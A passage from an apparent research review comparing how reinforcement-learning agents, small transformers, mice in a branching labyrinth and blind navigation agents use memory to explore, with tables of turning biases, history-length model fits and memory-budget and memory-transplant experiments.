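DQN++H and DRQN++H received the last four observations, just enough to work out from the descriptions alone which exits they had tried, since a dead end whose only exit is to the west must lie to the east. The recurrent agents' training also covered this span. Yuan and colleagues trained them on sequences of eight steps, starting with an empty memory, and used the first four steps to fill the memory and the other four to adjust the network.

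DQN++H, DRQN++ and DRQN++H could all have learned to search with a memory, or they could have learned the reactive rule and used their extra history for something else. Yuan and colleagues found that recurrence helped agents learn their training games, especially in harder modes. Keeping a record of tried exits could explain this, but so could memorising routes. They report no bigrams for these agents, and even an anticlockwise order would not have shown whether the agents searched with a memory or followed the reactive rule.

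A history ablation could test whether DRQN++ needs its recurrent memory. An analyst could empty the memory before every step but leave the previous command in place. If the agent still solved unseen games in the same order, it would not have needed the memory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory is normally empty only at the start of a game.

### Tests that would separate the mechanisms

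The next table gives each mechanism's prediction for five changes to the game. The second and third rows use the five-room map, and the column for memorised routes assumes the agent has trained on that map.

| Change | Reactive rule | Search with a memory | Memorised route | Order of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the agent in the ring from the first section, heading anticlockwise | circles forever | finds the goal | has no route for a new map | circles forever |
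| On the second visit to B, give the previous command as "go north" | goes east | goes north | goes north | goes east |
| After the fourth command, move the agent from C to B | goes east | goes north | goes north | goes east |
| Swap the names of two rooms before the game starts | no change | no change | may take the other room's exit | no change |
| Mention the exits in reverse order | no change | no change | may not recognise the room | takes exits clockwise |

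Yuan and colleagues planned to try maps with loops, where they expected wall-following to fail. A reactive agent would circle forever on such a map, but so could an agent with memory. The agent in the table recognises rooms it has seen before. Another agent might remember only the way back to the start and the exits it has tried in each room along that way. Because it doesn't recognise rooms, it would treat the first room as new after completing a loop and set off again. It treats a map with loops as an endless map without any, so it issues the same commands as the reactive agent there too.

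A false previous command does separate these two agents. On its second visit to B, the agent has just come back from C, so its true previous command is "go west". If the reactive agent receives "go north" instead, it acts as though it had come from A and goes east. It visits C and D again and returns to B four moves later, when the true command sends it north to the coin. An agent with either kind of memory has already recorded that it tried east, so it goes north at once.

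Moving the agent between rooms tests whether its memory is tied to particular rooms. Researchers have done this with agents in other tasks. The reactive agent responds to B's exits and its own last command, so it goes back into the branch it has just explored. The agent that recognises B remembers trying the east exit there.

The analyst should write the new descriptions by rearranging phrases from the training games. If they contained words the agent had never seen in training, it might be unable to read the exits, and any of the four mechanisms would then fail. The analyst should also swap room names in a game the agent has trained on, because in an unseen game it has no learned route for the swap to disrupt.

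### A transformer that learns to search with a memory

A network can learn to search with a memory when trained on reward alone, at least in a simplified setting. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer, a type of network that can consult its whole input history at each step. The transformer acts as an agent exploring a tree of rooms, each with either k branches leading down or none. The agent sees which room it is in and whether that room is a branching point, a wrong dead end or the goal. It can go up, or down any numbered branch. It receives a reward only at the goal, and taking a branch it has already tried ends the attempt.

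The network has two attention heads, each of which compares the current step with the steps in the history and averages information from those that match. One head finds the earlier times the agent left its current room and lowers the scores of the branches the agent took then. The other raises the score for going up at a wrong dead end and lowers it at a branching point.

An example with three branches shows how the heads work together. One head gives tried branches a penalty of 30, and the other assigns simple values. The network picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its score.

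| Situation | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New branching point | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Branch 2 tried | 1 | −29 | 1 | −3 |
| Branches 1 and 2 tried | −14 | −14 | 1 | −3 |
| All branches tried | −9 | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| Wrong dead end | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The agent chooses at random among untried branches. Because the first head takes an average, the penalty on each branch shrinks from 30 to 15 to 10 as the agent tries more of them. The penalty must still be large enough after the third branch to make going up the best option. With these numbers, the agent then goes up 99.3% of the time.

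Yang and colleagues prove that training can produce this mechanism, starting with all weights at zero. They first train the network on one-level trees. It learns to avoid tried branches and to come back from dead ends, but its success rate on deeper trees falls by roughly a factor of k with each extra level. The only branching point in a one-level tree is the root, which has no way up, so the agent gets no practice leaving a room after trying all its branches. They then train the penalty alone on two-level trees. After that, the agent finds the goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired on every tree up to a depth fixed in advance.

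The proof covers a simplified transformer and a training schedule suited to it, and the bound on training time grows exponentially with the chosen depth. In simulations with three branches, agents trained on trees of one and two levels behaved as the theory predicts on trees of up to four levels.

A reactive rule could not have solved Yang and colleagues' tree task. "Up" is the same command whichever branch the agent is leaving, so the agent needs older history to know which branch it has tried. In Coin Collector, the previous command is enough to identify the exit the agent just came through, since "go west" always brings it in through the east exit. The tree result makes it plausible that agents like DRQN++ search with a memory, but it does not show what a network learns when the previous command is enough.

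### What random choices would look like

An agent that searched Coin Collector's hard games in this way would produce a different bigram table from DQN++'s. The next table gives the share of each kind of turn among all pairs of moves, leaving aside the ends of the chain and assuming, as before, that the path is equally likely to turn left, turn right or go straight on.

| How the agent chooses | Right | Straight on | Left | Back |
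|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticlockwise, with or without a memory | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Random untried exit, with a memory | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Random exit except the way back, no memory | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Any open exit at random, no memory | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that remembers which exits it has tried produces the same bigrams as one that only avoids turning back, but sequences of four commands can distinguish them. Suppose the agent goes north into a room, east into a dead end and west back out. An agent with a memory never goes south next, because it has already used that exit and still has an untried one, whereas an agent without a memory goes south a third of the time. Longer sequences can therefore reveal a memory when the agent chooses exits at random, but not when it always takes them in anticlockwise order.

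Yang and colleagues' network can also learn a fixed order. If the goal is equally likely to be down any branch, every policy that always succeeds takes the same number of steps on average, so the reward doesn't favour any order. If some branches are more likely than others, the fastest complete search tries the most likely first. Yang and colleagues prove that this is the best policy when later rewards count for slightly less, and that their network can carry it out. In simulations, the network learned this order when the three branches had probabilities of about 37%, 33% and 30%.

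The branches can be numbered anticlockwise from the way back. An agent that ranks branch 1 above branch 2 and branch 2 above branch 3 would issue the same commands as DQN++ in a hard-mode room, but it would use its whole history to do so. A slight bias in the training maps could produce such an agent.

### A record of the route inside a transformer

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked inside a transformer that had learned to find rewards in tree-shaped mazes. The network receives a log of moves, usually 800, made by a random explorer in a new maze. It then receives a room's code and has to choose the best action there: stay, go up, go down left, or go down right. Fang and Rajan trained it on the correct answers for many mazes and tested it on a full maze of 127 rooms with unfamiliar codes.

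From any room off the route between the root and the reward, the best policy is to climb until reaching that route and then follow it down. An agent that does this looks as though it plans its path at each step, but the network's choices did not change when Fang and Rajan stopped it from consulting, at the moment of decision, log entries about the rooms between its current room and the reward.

In one proposed mechanism, the network works out the route while it processes the log and marks the entries on that route. When it later chooses a move, it looks for marked entries about its current room. If it finds one, it goes left or right accordingly, and otherwise it goes up. The correct move is left or right in only six of the 127 rooms, so going up is a good default.

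Part of the evidence for the marks is that a simple classifier could predict, from the network's internal representation of an entry, whether the entry lay on the route. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A further intervention gives better evidence about whether it does. The output did not change when the last layer had access only to entries about the current room that lay on the route, but it got worse when the layer had access only to entries about that room that lay off the route.

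Fang and Rajan analysed the best of several trained networks, so the others may work differently. Their network also learned from another explorer's log, so it did not have to search for itself. Still, its memory contains the result of a calculation about the maze as well as a list of past moves, and a count of commands would miss that possibility. When they removed all information about the reward, the network went up from almost every room except the root, so a record of it climbing looks much the same whether or not it has information about where the reward is.

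## Mice in a branching labyrinth: how many past turns predict the next

Yuan and colleagues knew exactly what information DQN++ received. Nobody knows this for an animal, so researchers have to estimate from its behaviour how much of the past its choices depend on. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) estimates this for mice in a loop-free maze.

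The entrance leads to a T-junction, each arm of which leads to another T-junction, and so on for six levels. This gives 63 junctions and 64 end points. One end point has a water port that releases a drop and then shuts off for 90 seconds. Each mouse could walk freely between its cage and the dark maze for seven hours while a camera filmed it from below. Ten of the 20 mice were short of water and could drink only at the port, and the other ten had water in their cages. One mouse barely entered the maze, so the results cover 19. The researchers reduced each film to a list of the junctions and end points the mouse passed through, with an average of about 15,000 steps per mouse.

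The researchers counted everything except direct walks to the port and to the exit as exploration. It took up 84% of the thirsty mice's time in the maze and 95% of the others'.

A mouse's exploration score is 32 divided by the number of visits to end points it needed to see 32 different ones. One mouse needed 76 visits, which gives 0.42. The average was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for a walker that picks exits at random and 1 for an ideal searcher that never repeats an end point.

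An ideal search of the maze requires neither perfect memory nor complete knowledge of the maze, although Rosenberg and colleagues describe the ideal searcher as having both. An agent that always follows the right-hand wall explores a loop-free maze branch by branch, so it too reaches 64 different end points in 64 visits. The mice explored less than half as efficiently as this reactive policy.

### Four turning probabilities

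A mouse can enter a T-junction from the stem, on its way deeper into the maze, or from the bar, on its way back out of a branch. Rosenberg and colleagues used four probabilities to summarise the choices mice made while exploring. The next table gives the averages for the thirsty mice, reported in *Innate Navigation* (Rosenberg, 2022), and the values that two simple policies would produce.

| Situation | Choice | Mice | Random exits | Right-hand wall-follower |
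|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters from the stem | goes on, not back | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Enters from the stem and goes on | switches between left and right branches | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Enters from the bar | goes on, not back | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Enters from the bar and goes on | turns into the stem | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The estimates come from a kind of bigram table, for which the researchers sorted steps into four types (inward or outward, along a left or a right branch) and counted which type followed which. Suppose that after 100 inward steps along a left branch, a mouse next takes the right branch 55 times, takes the left branch 22 times and turns back 23 times, and that the counts after a right branch are the same with left and right swapped. The first probability, that the mouse continues inward, is then 77/100, or 0.77. The second, that it switches sides when it continues, is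 55/77, or 0.71.

These four numbers do not distinguish left from right, so they would be the same for a right-hand wall-follower and for a walker that never turns back at a junction but otherwise chooses at random. The full table of step types would separate the two, because only the wall-follower always takes the right branch when it enters from the stem. The mice were not strict wall-followers, since they turned back at about a fifth of junctions.

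A simulated walker with a mouse's four probabilities reached about 87% of that mouse's efficiency. A random walker reaches 60%, so the biases account for about two thirds of the difference in efficiency between a random walker and the mice. They help because a walker that keeps moving forward and tends to turn towards the exit leaves a branch it has just searched, while a random walker keeps going back to the same few end points.

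The biases also explain part of the mice's apparent preference for certain places. The mice visited some end points more than ten times as often as others, and favoured the outermost ones over the innermost by a factor of 2.2. The simulated walkers, which had no information about their location, favoured the outermost ones by a factor of 1.97. They reproduced 51% of the variation in visits across end points for the mice that had water in their cage.

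The probabilities hardly differed between mice, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 or less, and thirst made no noticeable difference. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the rules may be innate, because tunnels are part of a mouse's natural habitat. But all the estimates come from one maze, so they don't show whether mice follow the same rules in tunnels with loops.

### How to test whether more history helps

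A model of order k predicts the next action from the last k actions, so a bigram table has k = 1. Rosenberg and colleagues instead used k to count places, including the current junction and the k − 1 places before it. With k = 2, the model uses the mouse's current junction and the side from which it entered.

To fit such a model, the analyst counts how often each history h led to each action a. With three exits, the estimated probability is

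p(a | h) = (n(h, a) + 1) / (n(h) + 3),

where n(h, a) is the number of times action a followed history h, and n(h) is the total for that history. The added 1 for each exit prevents the model from giving a probability of zero to an action just because it hasn't occurred yet.

The analyst then scores the model on data it was not fitted to. The score is the cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at what the mouse did:

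H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(aₜ | hₜ),

where the sum runs over the N held-out choices. An action to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that after a certain history a mouse went right 7 times, left 3 times and back 3 times. The model gives these actions probabilities of 8/16, 4/16 and 4/16. If the held-out choices after this history are right, right, left and back, the surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5 bits. A model that gave each exit a probability of 1/3 would average log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

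Now suppose the analyst splits this history into many longer ones, each occurring only once in the fitting data, and the extra steps don't affect the mouse's choice. If the mouse turned right after one of these histories, the model gives right a probability of 2/4 and the other two exits 1/4 each. It scores 1 bit on the fitting data, which looks like a big improvement. But if the mouse's true probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a new choice matches the earlier one only 3/8 of the time. The expected score on new data is 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 2 = 1.625 bits, which is worse than giving all three exits equal probability.

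Longer histories quickly become this rare. Each junction has three neighbours, so Rosenberg and colleagues put the number of histories at 63 × 3^(k−1). This overcounts somewhat from k = 3 onwards, because an end point has only one neighbour. Each history needs two probabilities, since the third follows from them. The last column below is 80% of an average mouse's steps, about 12,200, divided by the number of histories. The real figures for exploration differ because some of those steps were direct runs or forced moves out of end points.

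| k | Histories | Probabilities to estimate | Steps per history, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 126 | 194 |
| 2 | 189 | 378 | 65 |
| 3 | 567 | 1,134 | 22 |
| 4 | 1,701 | 3,402 | 7 |
| 5 | 5,103 | 10,206 | 2 |
| 6 | 15,309 | 30,618 | 1 |

In *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns*, Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014) explain why choosing a history length requires held-out data or a penalty for complexity. A model with a longer history can always make the same predictions as one with a shorter history, so without smoothing it never fits the data it was trained on worse. They demonstrated the problem on a sequence of random clicks, in which earlier clicks had no influence on later ones.

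They also found that the answer depends on how the analyst describes the steps. When they modelled people's paths through websites page by page, the data were so sparse that every method favoured a model that used at most the current page. When they replaced each page with its topic, the best models used the last two or three topics.

### Where longer histories stopped helping the mouse models

Rosenberg and colleagues fitted their models to 80% of each mouse's exploration and tested them on the other 20%, rotating through five splits. They scored only the choices at T-junctions. With a separate count for every junction, the models began to overfit beyond k = 2.

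Two changes showed that this limit came from the amount of data. First, the researchers pooled the counts from all left-branch junctions at the same level, and did the same for right-branch junctions. This cut the cross-entropy by about 5% and made longer histories useful. Second, they let the history length vary, keeping a long history only if it occurred often enough. The best models then used about four places on average, including the current one, and sometimes as many as six. An analyst who stopped at the first result might have concluded that mice use only their current junction and the side they entered from.

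The best models scored 1.24 bits per choice, and guessing scored 1.585. A model using only the four turning probabilities scored roughly 1.46 bits, about 18% worse than the best models. (The averages in the table above imply 1.44 bits for a mouse coming from the stem and 1.45 for one coming from the bar.) These turning biases account for about two thirds of the gap in efficiency between a random walk and the mice, but only just over a third of the best models' improvement over guessing. A model can match an agent's overall performance and still miss much of what determines its individual choices.

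The best models score better partly because they use the level of the junction and whether it lies on a left or right branch, as well as the history of turns. Simulated mice that followed the more elaborate models came no closer to the real animals' efficiency at exploring than those with four biases.

A shorter history was enough to predict the next move in *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, where mice moved between targets and did better if they varied their sequence. By the end of the experiment, the previous left or right move helped predict the next one, but the move before that did not improve the prediction.

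A longer history can also improve prediction when the animal doesn't remember it. If a mouse has walked steadily outwards for three junctions, the analyst can guess that it may be going home, even if the mouse is responding only to its current goal and position. Two later models of the labyrinth data represent goals explicitly. In one, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a mouse switch between goals, each with its own reward, and let its actions depend on the last few places it visited. They report that this predicts behaviour better than models without history.

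Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent network to infer the mouse's goal at each step, and recover three goals that correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data, their model reached a log-likelihood of −0.65 (closer to zero is better), compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model and −0.87 for a single-goal version of their own. But the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step, so the score shows how well three goals account for the mouse's choices but doesn't measure how well the past predicts them.

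The history test can show that past steps help predict the next one, but not where the mouse stores that information. If using a longer history doesn't improve the predictions, the reason may only be that there is too little data to fit it. Testing on held-out choices from the same night also doesn't show how the mouse would behave in a different maze.

### Direct runs to water and home

The local model does not explain the direct runs to water, which Rosenberg and colleagues had set aside. After about ten drinks, a thirsty mouse could walk from the entrance to the water port without a mistake, which requires choosing the correct one of three exits six times. Thirsty mice began 51% of their visits to the maze with such a run. A mouse that followed only the average turning biases would go straight to any given end point at most 2% of the time, even if the route alternated left and right turns.

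A mouse could find the water by following a scent trail, which would be a form of external memory. In a test with four mice that knew the route, the maze or its floor was rotated by 180 degrees, so that any trail now led to the end point opposite the water. Three of the four went to the correct port first, and the fourth visited the opposite end point once before finding it. Visits to the opposite end point increased by a factor of 1.8, so the mice noticed the change, but they didn't need a scent trail to find water. The test covered only the route to water, so scent might still help mice avoid corridors they have recently explored.

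A memorised sequence of six turns would be enough to get a mouse from the entrance to the water port. It would also explain why thirsty mice often visited the end point opposite the port, where the sequence leads after one wrong turn at the first junction. It can't explain how mice later took direct paths to water from many parts of the maze. In five of the ten thirsty mice, long direct paths suddenly became more common at a moment the researchers could date to within a few minutes.

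The mice also found their way home on their first trip. Nearly all of them started their first run home from an end point, and most didn't retrace the path they had taken in. Every visit has to end with a run home of some length, but a walker with the mice's biases would start that run from an end point in about 21% of visits (0.77⁶), because its last run home is as likely to start at a given depth as its first walk in is to end there.

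A mouse could get home from any end point in this maze by following a reactive rule, which is to turn into the stem at every T-junction, because every stem points towards the entrance. Its return home is therefore not clear evidence that it has a map. The rule depends on the orientation of the junctions, so it would be an environment shortcut if the intended class were all loop-free mazes. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test whether mice use this rule, but they could do so in a maze where the way home runs along the bar at some junctions.

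Efficient exploration doesn't require a long-term memory of places, but the mice may have one. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) studied mutant mice that lacked these two brain regions, which are often credited with rapid learning and memory. In a different labyrinth, the mutants still learned a complex route within hours and remembered the task for weeks. Their main deficit was inefficient exploration, which delayed their learning. Exploration and route learning therefore depend at least partly on different circuits. A table of the mutants' turns could show whether they had lost the usual turning biases or something the biases don't capture.

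### Mice and trained agents that succeed equally often

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared mice with reinforcement-learning agents. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena with obstacles to reach water, while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. The agents did the same task in simulation, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each puff of air. The mice reached the goal without being caught in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%.

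The mice and the agents had similar success rates but took very different paths. About 70% of the mice's paths followed walls, compared with none of the agents', which went almost straight to the goal. The mice visited 77% of the arena and the agents 21.3%.

Han and colleagues used "wall-following" in a different sense, for paths with more than 70% of their positions within a tenth of the arena's diameter from the wall. A strip of that width along the outer wall covers roughly 36–41% of a hexagonal floor, depending on how one measures the diameter, so the mice clearly favoured the edge. But this measures where the animal walks, not the order in which it takes exits. An animal or agent could stay near the wall without following any exit order, or take exits in strict rotation while keeping to the middle of every corridor. Biologists call the mice's habit of staying near walls thigmotaxis and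 associate it with anxiety.

Han and colleagues then multiplied the penalties in the agents' training by 200, which made the agents take more varied paths and follow walls more. They also penalised situations in which an agent's possible actions differed widely in estimated value, which made the agents wait near the entrance, as mice do. With both changes, the overlap between the places visited by agents and mice rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. That figure does not account for how often they visited each place, and the retrained agents still used the centre more than the mice did. The researchers suspect that mice stay near walls by instinct even after they have learned the task, while the agents learn that the centre is faster once they can cross it safely.

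## Blind navigation agents: wall-following with a long memory

A wall-following path doesn't show how much an agent remembers, but researchers can test this in a trained network by limiting its memory and seeing what changes. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test on agents that walked along walls much as a wall-follower with almost no memory would. The test showed that the agents depended on events from hundreds of steps earlier.

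### Reaching a point in an unseen house

The blind agents' only sensor measured their own movement, which gave them their position and heading relative to where they started. With no camera or sense of touch, they could not directly detect when they hit a wall.

Each task put an agent at a random place in a digital copy of a real house and gave it the coordinates of a goal, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

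The network was an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that DRQN used in Coin Collector. At each step it received the goal, its current position and heading, a signal that the goal was near, and its previous action. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route, and a bonus for stopping at the goal. Wijmans and colleagues trained it in 483 digital scenes for about two billion steps, then tested it on 1,008 tasks in 18 scenes it had never seen. In every test task, the shortest route was at least 10% longer than a straight line.

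Path efficiency here is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's path, or zero if the agent fails the task. An agent that reaches the goal after walking 16 m when the shortest route is 10 m scores 62.5%, which is about the blind agents' average.

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent, new houses | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with the better turning direction supplied | 100% | 46.0% |
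| Agent with a depth camera, new houses | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Blind agent trained in one house, same house | 100% | 99% |
| Blind agent trained in one house, new house | 0% | 0% |

The agent with a camera comes from another team, which trained it on a larger set of houses. It was no more likely to reach the goal than the blind agents, but it took much shorter routes.

### Shorter routes than the Bug algorithm

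The blind agents spent most of each task near a wall. This is wall-following in the loose sense that Han and colleagues used for their mice, and it doesn't imply a fixed order of exits.

The Bug algorithm, a classical method, produces similar paths. The agent turns towards the goal and walks straight until it hits a wall, then follows the wall to the other side and heads for the goal again. The main difficulty is choosing whether to go left or right at the wall, so Wijmans and colleagues built a version that receives the better direction from outside. Even this version reached only 46% efficiency.

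An agent that only ran the Bug algorithm could not have averaged 62.9%, so the resemblance to wall-following doesn't account for the blind agents' performance. The blind agents take shorter routes than the Bug algorithm but are less reliable, since the algorithm never failed. The 46% limit also applies only to this particular algorithm, and a wall-follower that left the wall sooner might do better without remembering any more.

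The routes may be shorter because the agent remembers what it has found out about the current house, or because its weights encode what houses are generally like, for instance that corridors have parallel walls. Relying on that general knowledge would be an environment shortcut if the intended class included caves or forests. Wijmans and colleagues tested only in copies of real buildings, and they say it is unclear whether their results would carry over to a drone in a large forest.

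### The same network in a single house

Walking along walls is odd for an agent whose reward favours short routes. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that the agents did it because they couldn't see and didn't know the house. To test whether not knowing the house mattered, they trained the same network in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the house instead of to each starting point. They repeated this in three houses.

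These agents memorised nearly perfect routes and did not follow walls. With fixed coordinates, the agent's position and goal determine the best next move. The task is therefore no longer partially observable, and the network can store the routes in its weights. In a new house the same coordinates refer to different rooms, which would explain why success there fell to zero.

The control agent's lack of wall-following is more informative than its failure. The network and the reward were the same as before, so wall-following depends on what the agent has to work out for itself. The agents' paths during training would already have suggested which one had memorised its house. But Wijmans and colleagues changed both the number of houses and the coordinates, so the control doesn't show the effect of either change alone. An agent trained in one house with coordinates that reset each time would know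 the house but not its location in it.

### Keeping only the last k observations

Normally, the network's memory is empty only at the start of a task. In the memory-budget test, Wijmans and colleagues emptied it before every move, then fed the trained network its last k observations in order and had it choose the move. With k = 3, the move at step 100 depends only on observations 98, 99 and 100.

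With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance rose with k and leveled off only at about 1,000 steps, in which the agents covered 89 m on average.

The failure at k = 1 is by itself weak evidence for a long memory, because a blind agent has to compare two positions to find out whether its last step forward was blocked. With one observation it can't detect walls, even though it still receives its previous action and so has the inputs of a reactive policy, which were enough in Coin Collector. The slow rise after k = 1 is the evidence for a long memory.

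The test also leaves the agent one kind of history, because the sensor supplies its coordinates at every step, and these are the sum of all its movements since the start. A short memory budget therefore makes the agent lose track of what it has bumped into, but not of where the goal is.

Suppose the goal is north of a long wall, and the only opening is to the west. The agent hits the wall, follows it east for 20 moves and bumps into a corner. It takes 18 turns to face west and 20 moves to get back to where it first hit the wall. By then the bump in the corner is 38 steps old, so with k = 30 it has dropped out of the agent's memory. The agent may carry on west because it is already facing that way, in which case its heading serves as a form of external memory. But if it hits something and has to choose a direction again, its last 30 observations contain no evidence that the east is a dead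 end.

An agent can depend on information from hundreds of steps ago while storing very little. If it decides at step 50 to keep the wall on its left, it needs only one bit to remember this at step 900, but a memory budget of 500 steps would erase that bit. The Pledge algorithm's turn count is also a small amount of information that may be needed for a long time. The budget test measures how old the useful information is, so it can't show whether the agent is storing a floor plan or a counter.

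The thousand-step figure also does not describe a typical task. A budget of k steps makes no difference until a task has lasted more than k steps. At the reported average speed and efficiency, a task with a shortest route of 30 m, the longest in the test set, would take about 535 steps. Any improvement as the budget grows from 535 to 1,000 steps must therefore come mainly from tasks in which the agent wandered unusually far.

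### The objection from unfamiliar states

Wijmans and colleagues point out that the network's poor choices in their test could come from an unfamiliar state as well as from the missing information. The network processes a shortened history as if the task had begun k steps ago, but an agent that had really started there might have moved differently. In the example above, the last 30 observations show an agent walking away from a corner for no visible reason. The network may never have encountered this with an otherwise empty memory.

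They responded by training new agents with a fixed budget from the beginning, so that a short history was normal for them. These agents did better than the original network when it was cut to the same budget, so the original curve overstates how much an agent loses by having a short memory. Performance still tended to rise with the budget, though, and even at k = 256 the new agents did worse than the agent with unlimited memory.

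They couldn't test memory budgets above 256 steps, because training with a budget of k takes roughly k times as much computation. The rise was also uneven, which they suspect is a side effect of the training method, since a larger budget acts like a larger batch of training data. Part of the shortfall at 256 may have the same cause. Judging by the retrained agents, information more than 256 steps old is probably useful for this task. The thousand-step figure describes how losing older information affects one trained network, and another agent might manage with a shorter memory.

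### Other agents trained with less memory

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) made a simpler comparison between agents with and without a recurrent network. Their simulated world is a grid of 96×96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9×11 window of it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep, and avoid predators. Its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

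Agents with a recurrent network first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. Agents without one often got trapped in small loops and died much sooner. An agent without memory would loop in the same way at room D of the seven-room maze.

The difference in performance held across five training runs, but the only illustration of the loops is a single path, which the researchers describe as representative. The experiment also compared only agents with a long memory and agents with none. It shows that memory helps in this world, but an agent that remembered only its last few steps might have escaped most of the loops.

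*Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a graded comparison of five controllers for a simulated four-legged robot with no camera. The controllers shared the same sensors and low-level walking software but differed in what they retained. The robot discovers that a branch is blocked only by walking into its end wall, and then has to back out and choose again at the junction. In a harder version, a longer detour separates the collision from the choice.

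| What the robot retains | Chose the open branch | Escaped after the longer detour |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8% | 0% |
| a reflex, based on the last half second | 5% | 0% |
| a short window of history | 86% | 20% |
| an ordinary recurrent memory | 93% | 57% |
| a recurrent memory trained to represent walls it has touched | 100% | 95% |

A researcher who used only the simpler task would have concluded that a short window is nearly as good as a recurrent memory. The robots in the first two rows went back into the blocked branch only 7% and 14% of the time, but according to Feng and colleagues, this is because the robots rarely reached a second choice. Taken alone, these low rates could be mistaken for a sign of good memory.

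### A sense of collision

To find out what the blind agents' memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues first looked for information about collisions. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the memory's 3,072 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to tell whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. It was right 98% of the time on new data. A classifier that used only ten of the numbers was right 96% of the time.

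When the researchers plotted those ten numbers for many steps, the points fell into four groups: one for collisions, one for successful steps forward, and two for turns. They compared the classifier's accuracy with 50% for random guessing, but if collisions are rare, always answering "no collision" would score well above 50%. The four groups are better evidence that the network has learned to detect collisions from its own movement.

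A blind agent can detect its latest collision by remembering only two positions, so this result explains how it can follow a wall but not why it needs hundreds of steps of history.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

Wijmans and colleagues addressed that question with a memory transplant. After an agent had walked from its start to its goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent, called a probe. The probe had the same sensors and network design, and it learned by reinforcement to do the same task with the copied memory as its starting state. It began at the first agent's starting point, in a house that neither had seen in training.

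The probe reached 85.0% efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. The researchers ran two controls to measure how much of this gain came from the memory. One probe started with an empty memory, and another received the memory of an untrained network with random weights, after the researchers had moved that network along the first agent's path.

| Memory given to the probe | Path efficiency | Detours removed |
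|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72% | 0.21 m |
| From an untrained network | about 72% | 0.23 m |
| From the trained agent | 85.0% | 0.52 m |

With the trained agent's memory, the probe scored 13 points higher on efficiency and 4 points higher on success than either control. The other 9 points of the 22-point efficiency gain must have a different cause, since the probe with an empty memory gained them too. The researchers left out tasks that the first agent had failed, which alone would raise its average efficiency to about 66%.

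An untrained network is a useful control because even random weights can preserve traces of the observations they process. The untrained network's memory helped no more than an empty one, so the first agent had learned in training to store the path in a useful form.

The last column is the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the probe's path, minus the average distance in the other direction. A detour that only the first agent made increases this value. Of 216 tasks that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one out-and-back detour, with an average length of 101 steps. The probe with the trained agent's memory left out more of these detours.

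The probe also rarely followed walls, although it walked between the same points in the same houses as the first agent. The narrowness of the houses alone therefore can't explain the first agent's habit. Together with the single-house control, this suggests that the agents follow walls while they lack information about the house and stop when they have it. An agent that followed walls by trying exits in a fixed order would keep doing so on its second trip.

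Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. The transplant supports the claim that the memory is a map in this modest sense. The memory worked equally well when the probe had to go from the goal back to the start, so it isn't just a list of commands to replay. But a short list of landmark coordinates along the direct route would also work in both directions. A stronger test would send the probe to a third place that the first agent had passed on the way. The researchers acknowledge that some definitions of a cognitive map require an agent to reach any goal from any starting place, which their experiments don't show.

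They also argue that the memory contains inferences about places the agent never visited. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, points on the probe's path were on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way out, and 0.55 m on the way back. Exact retracing would give zero, but these distances are only one or two forward steps, so a probe that cut corners within the same rooms and corridors could produce them.

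### Drawing a floor plan from the memory

In another test, the researchers trained a separate network to use the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 m of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true plans by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. If both plans covered 100 squares, these scores would correspond to about 49 and 22 shared squares.

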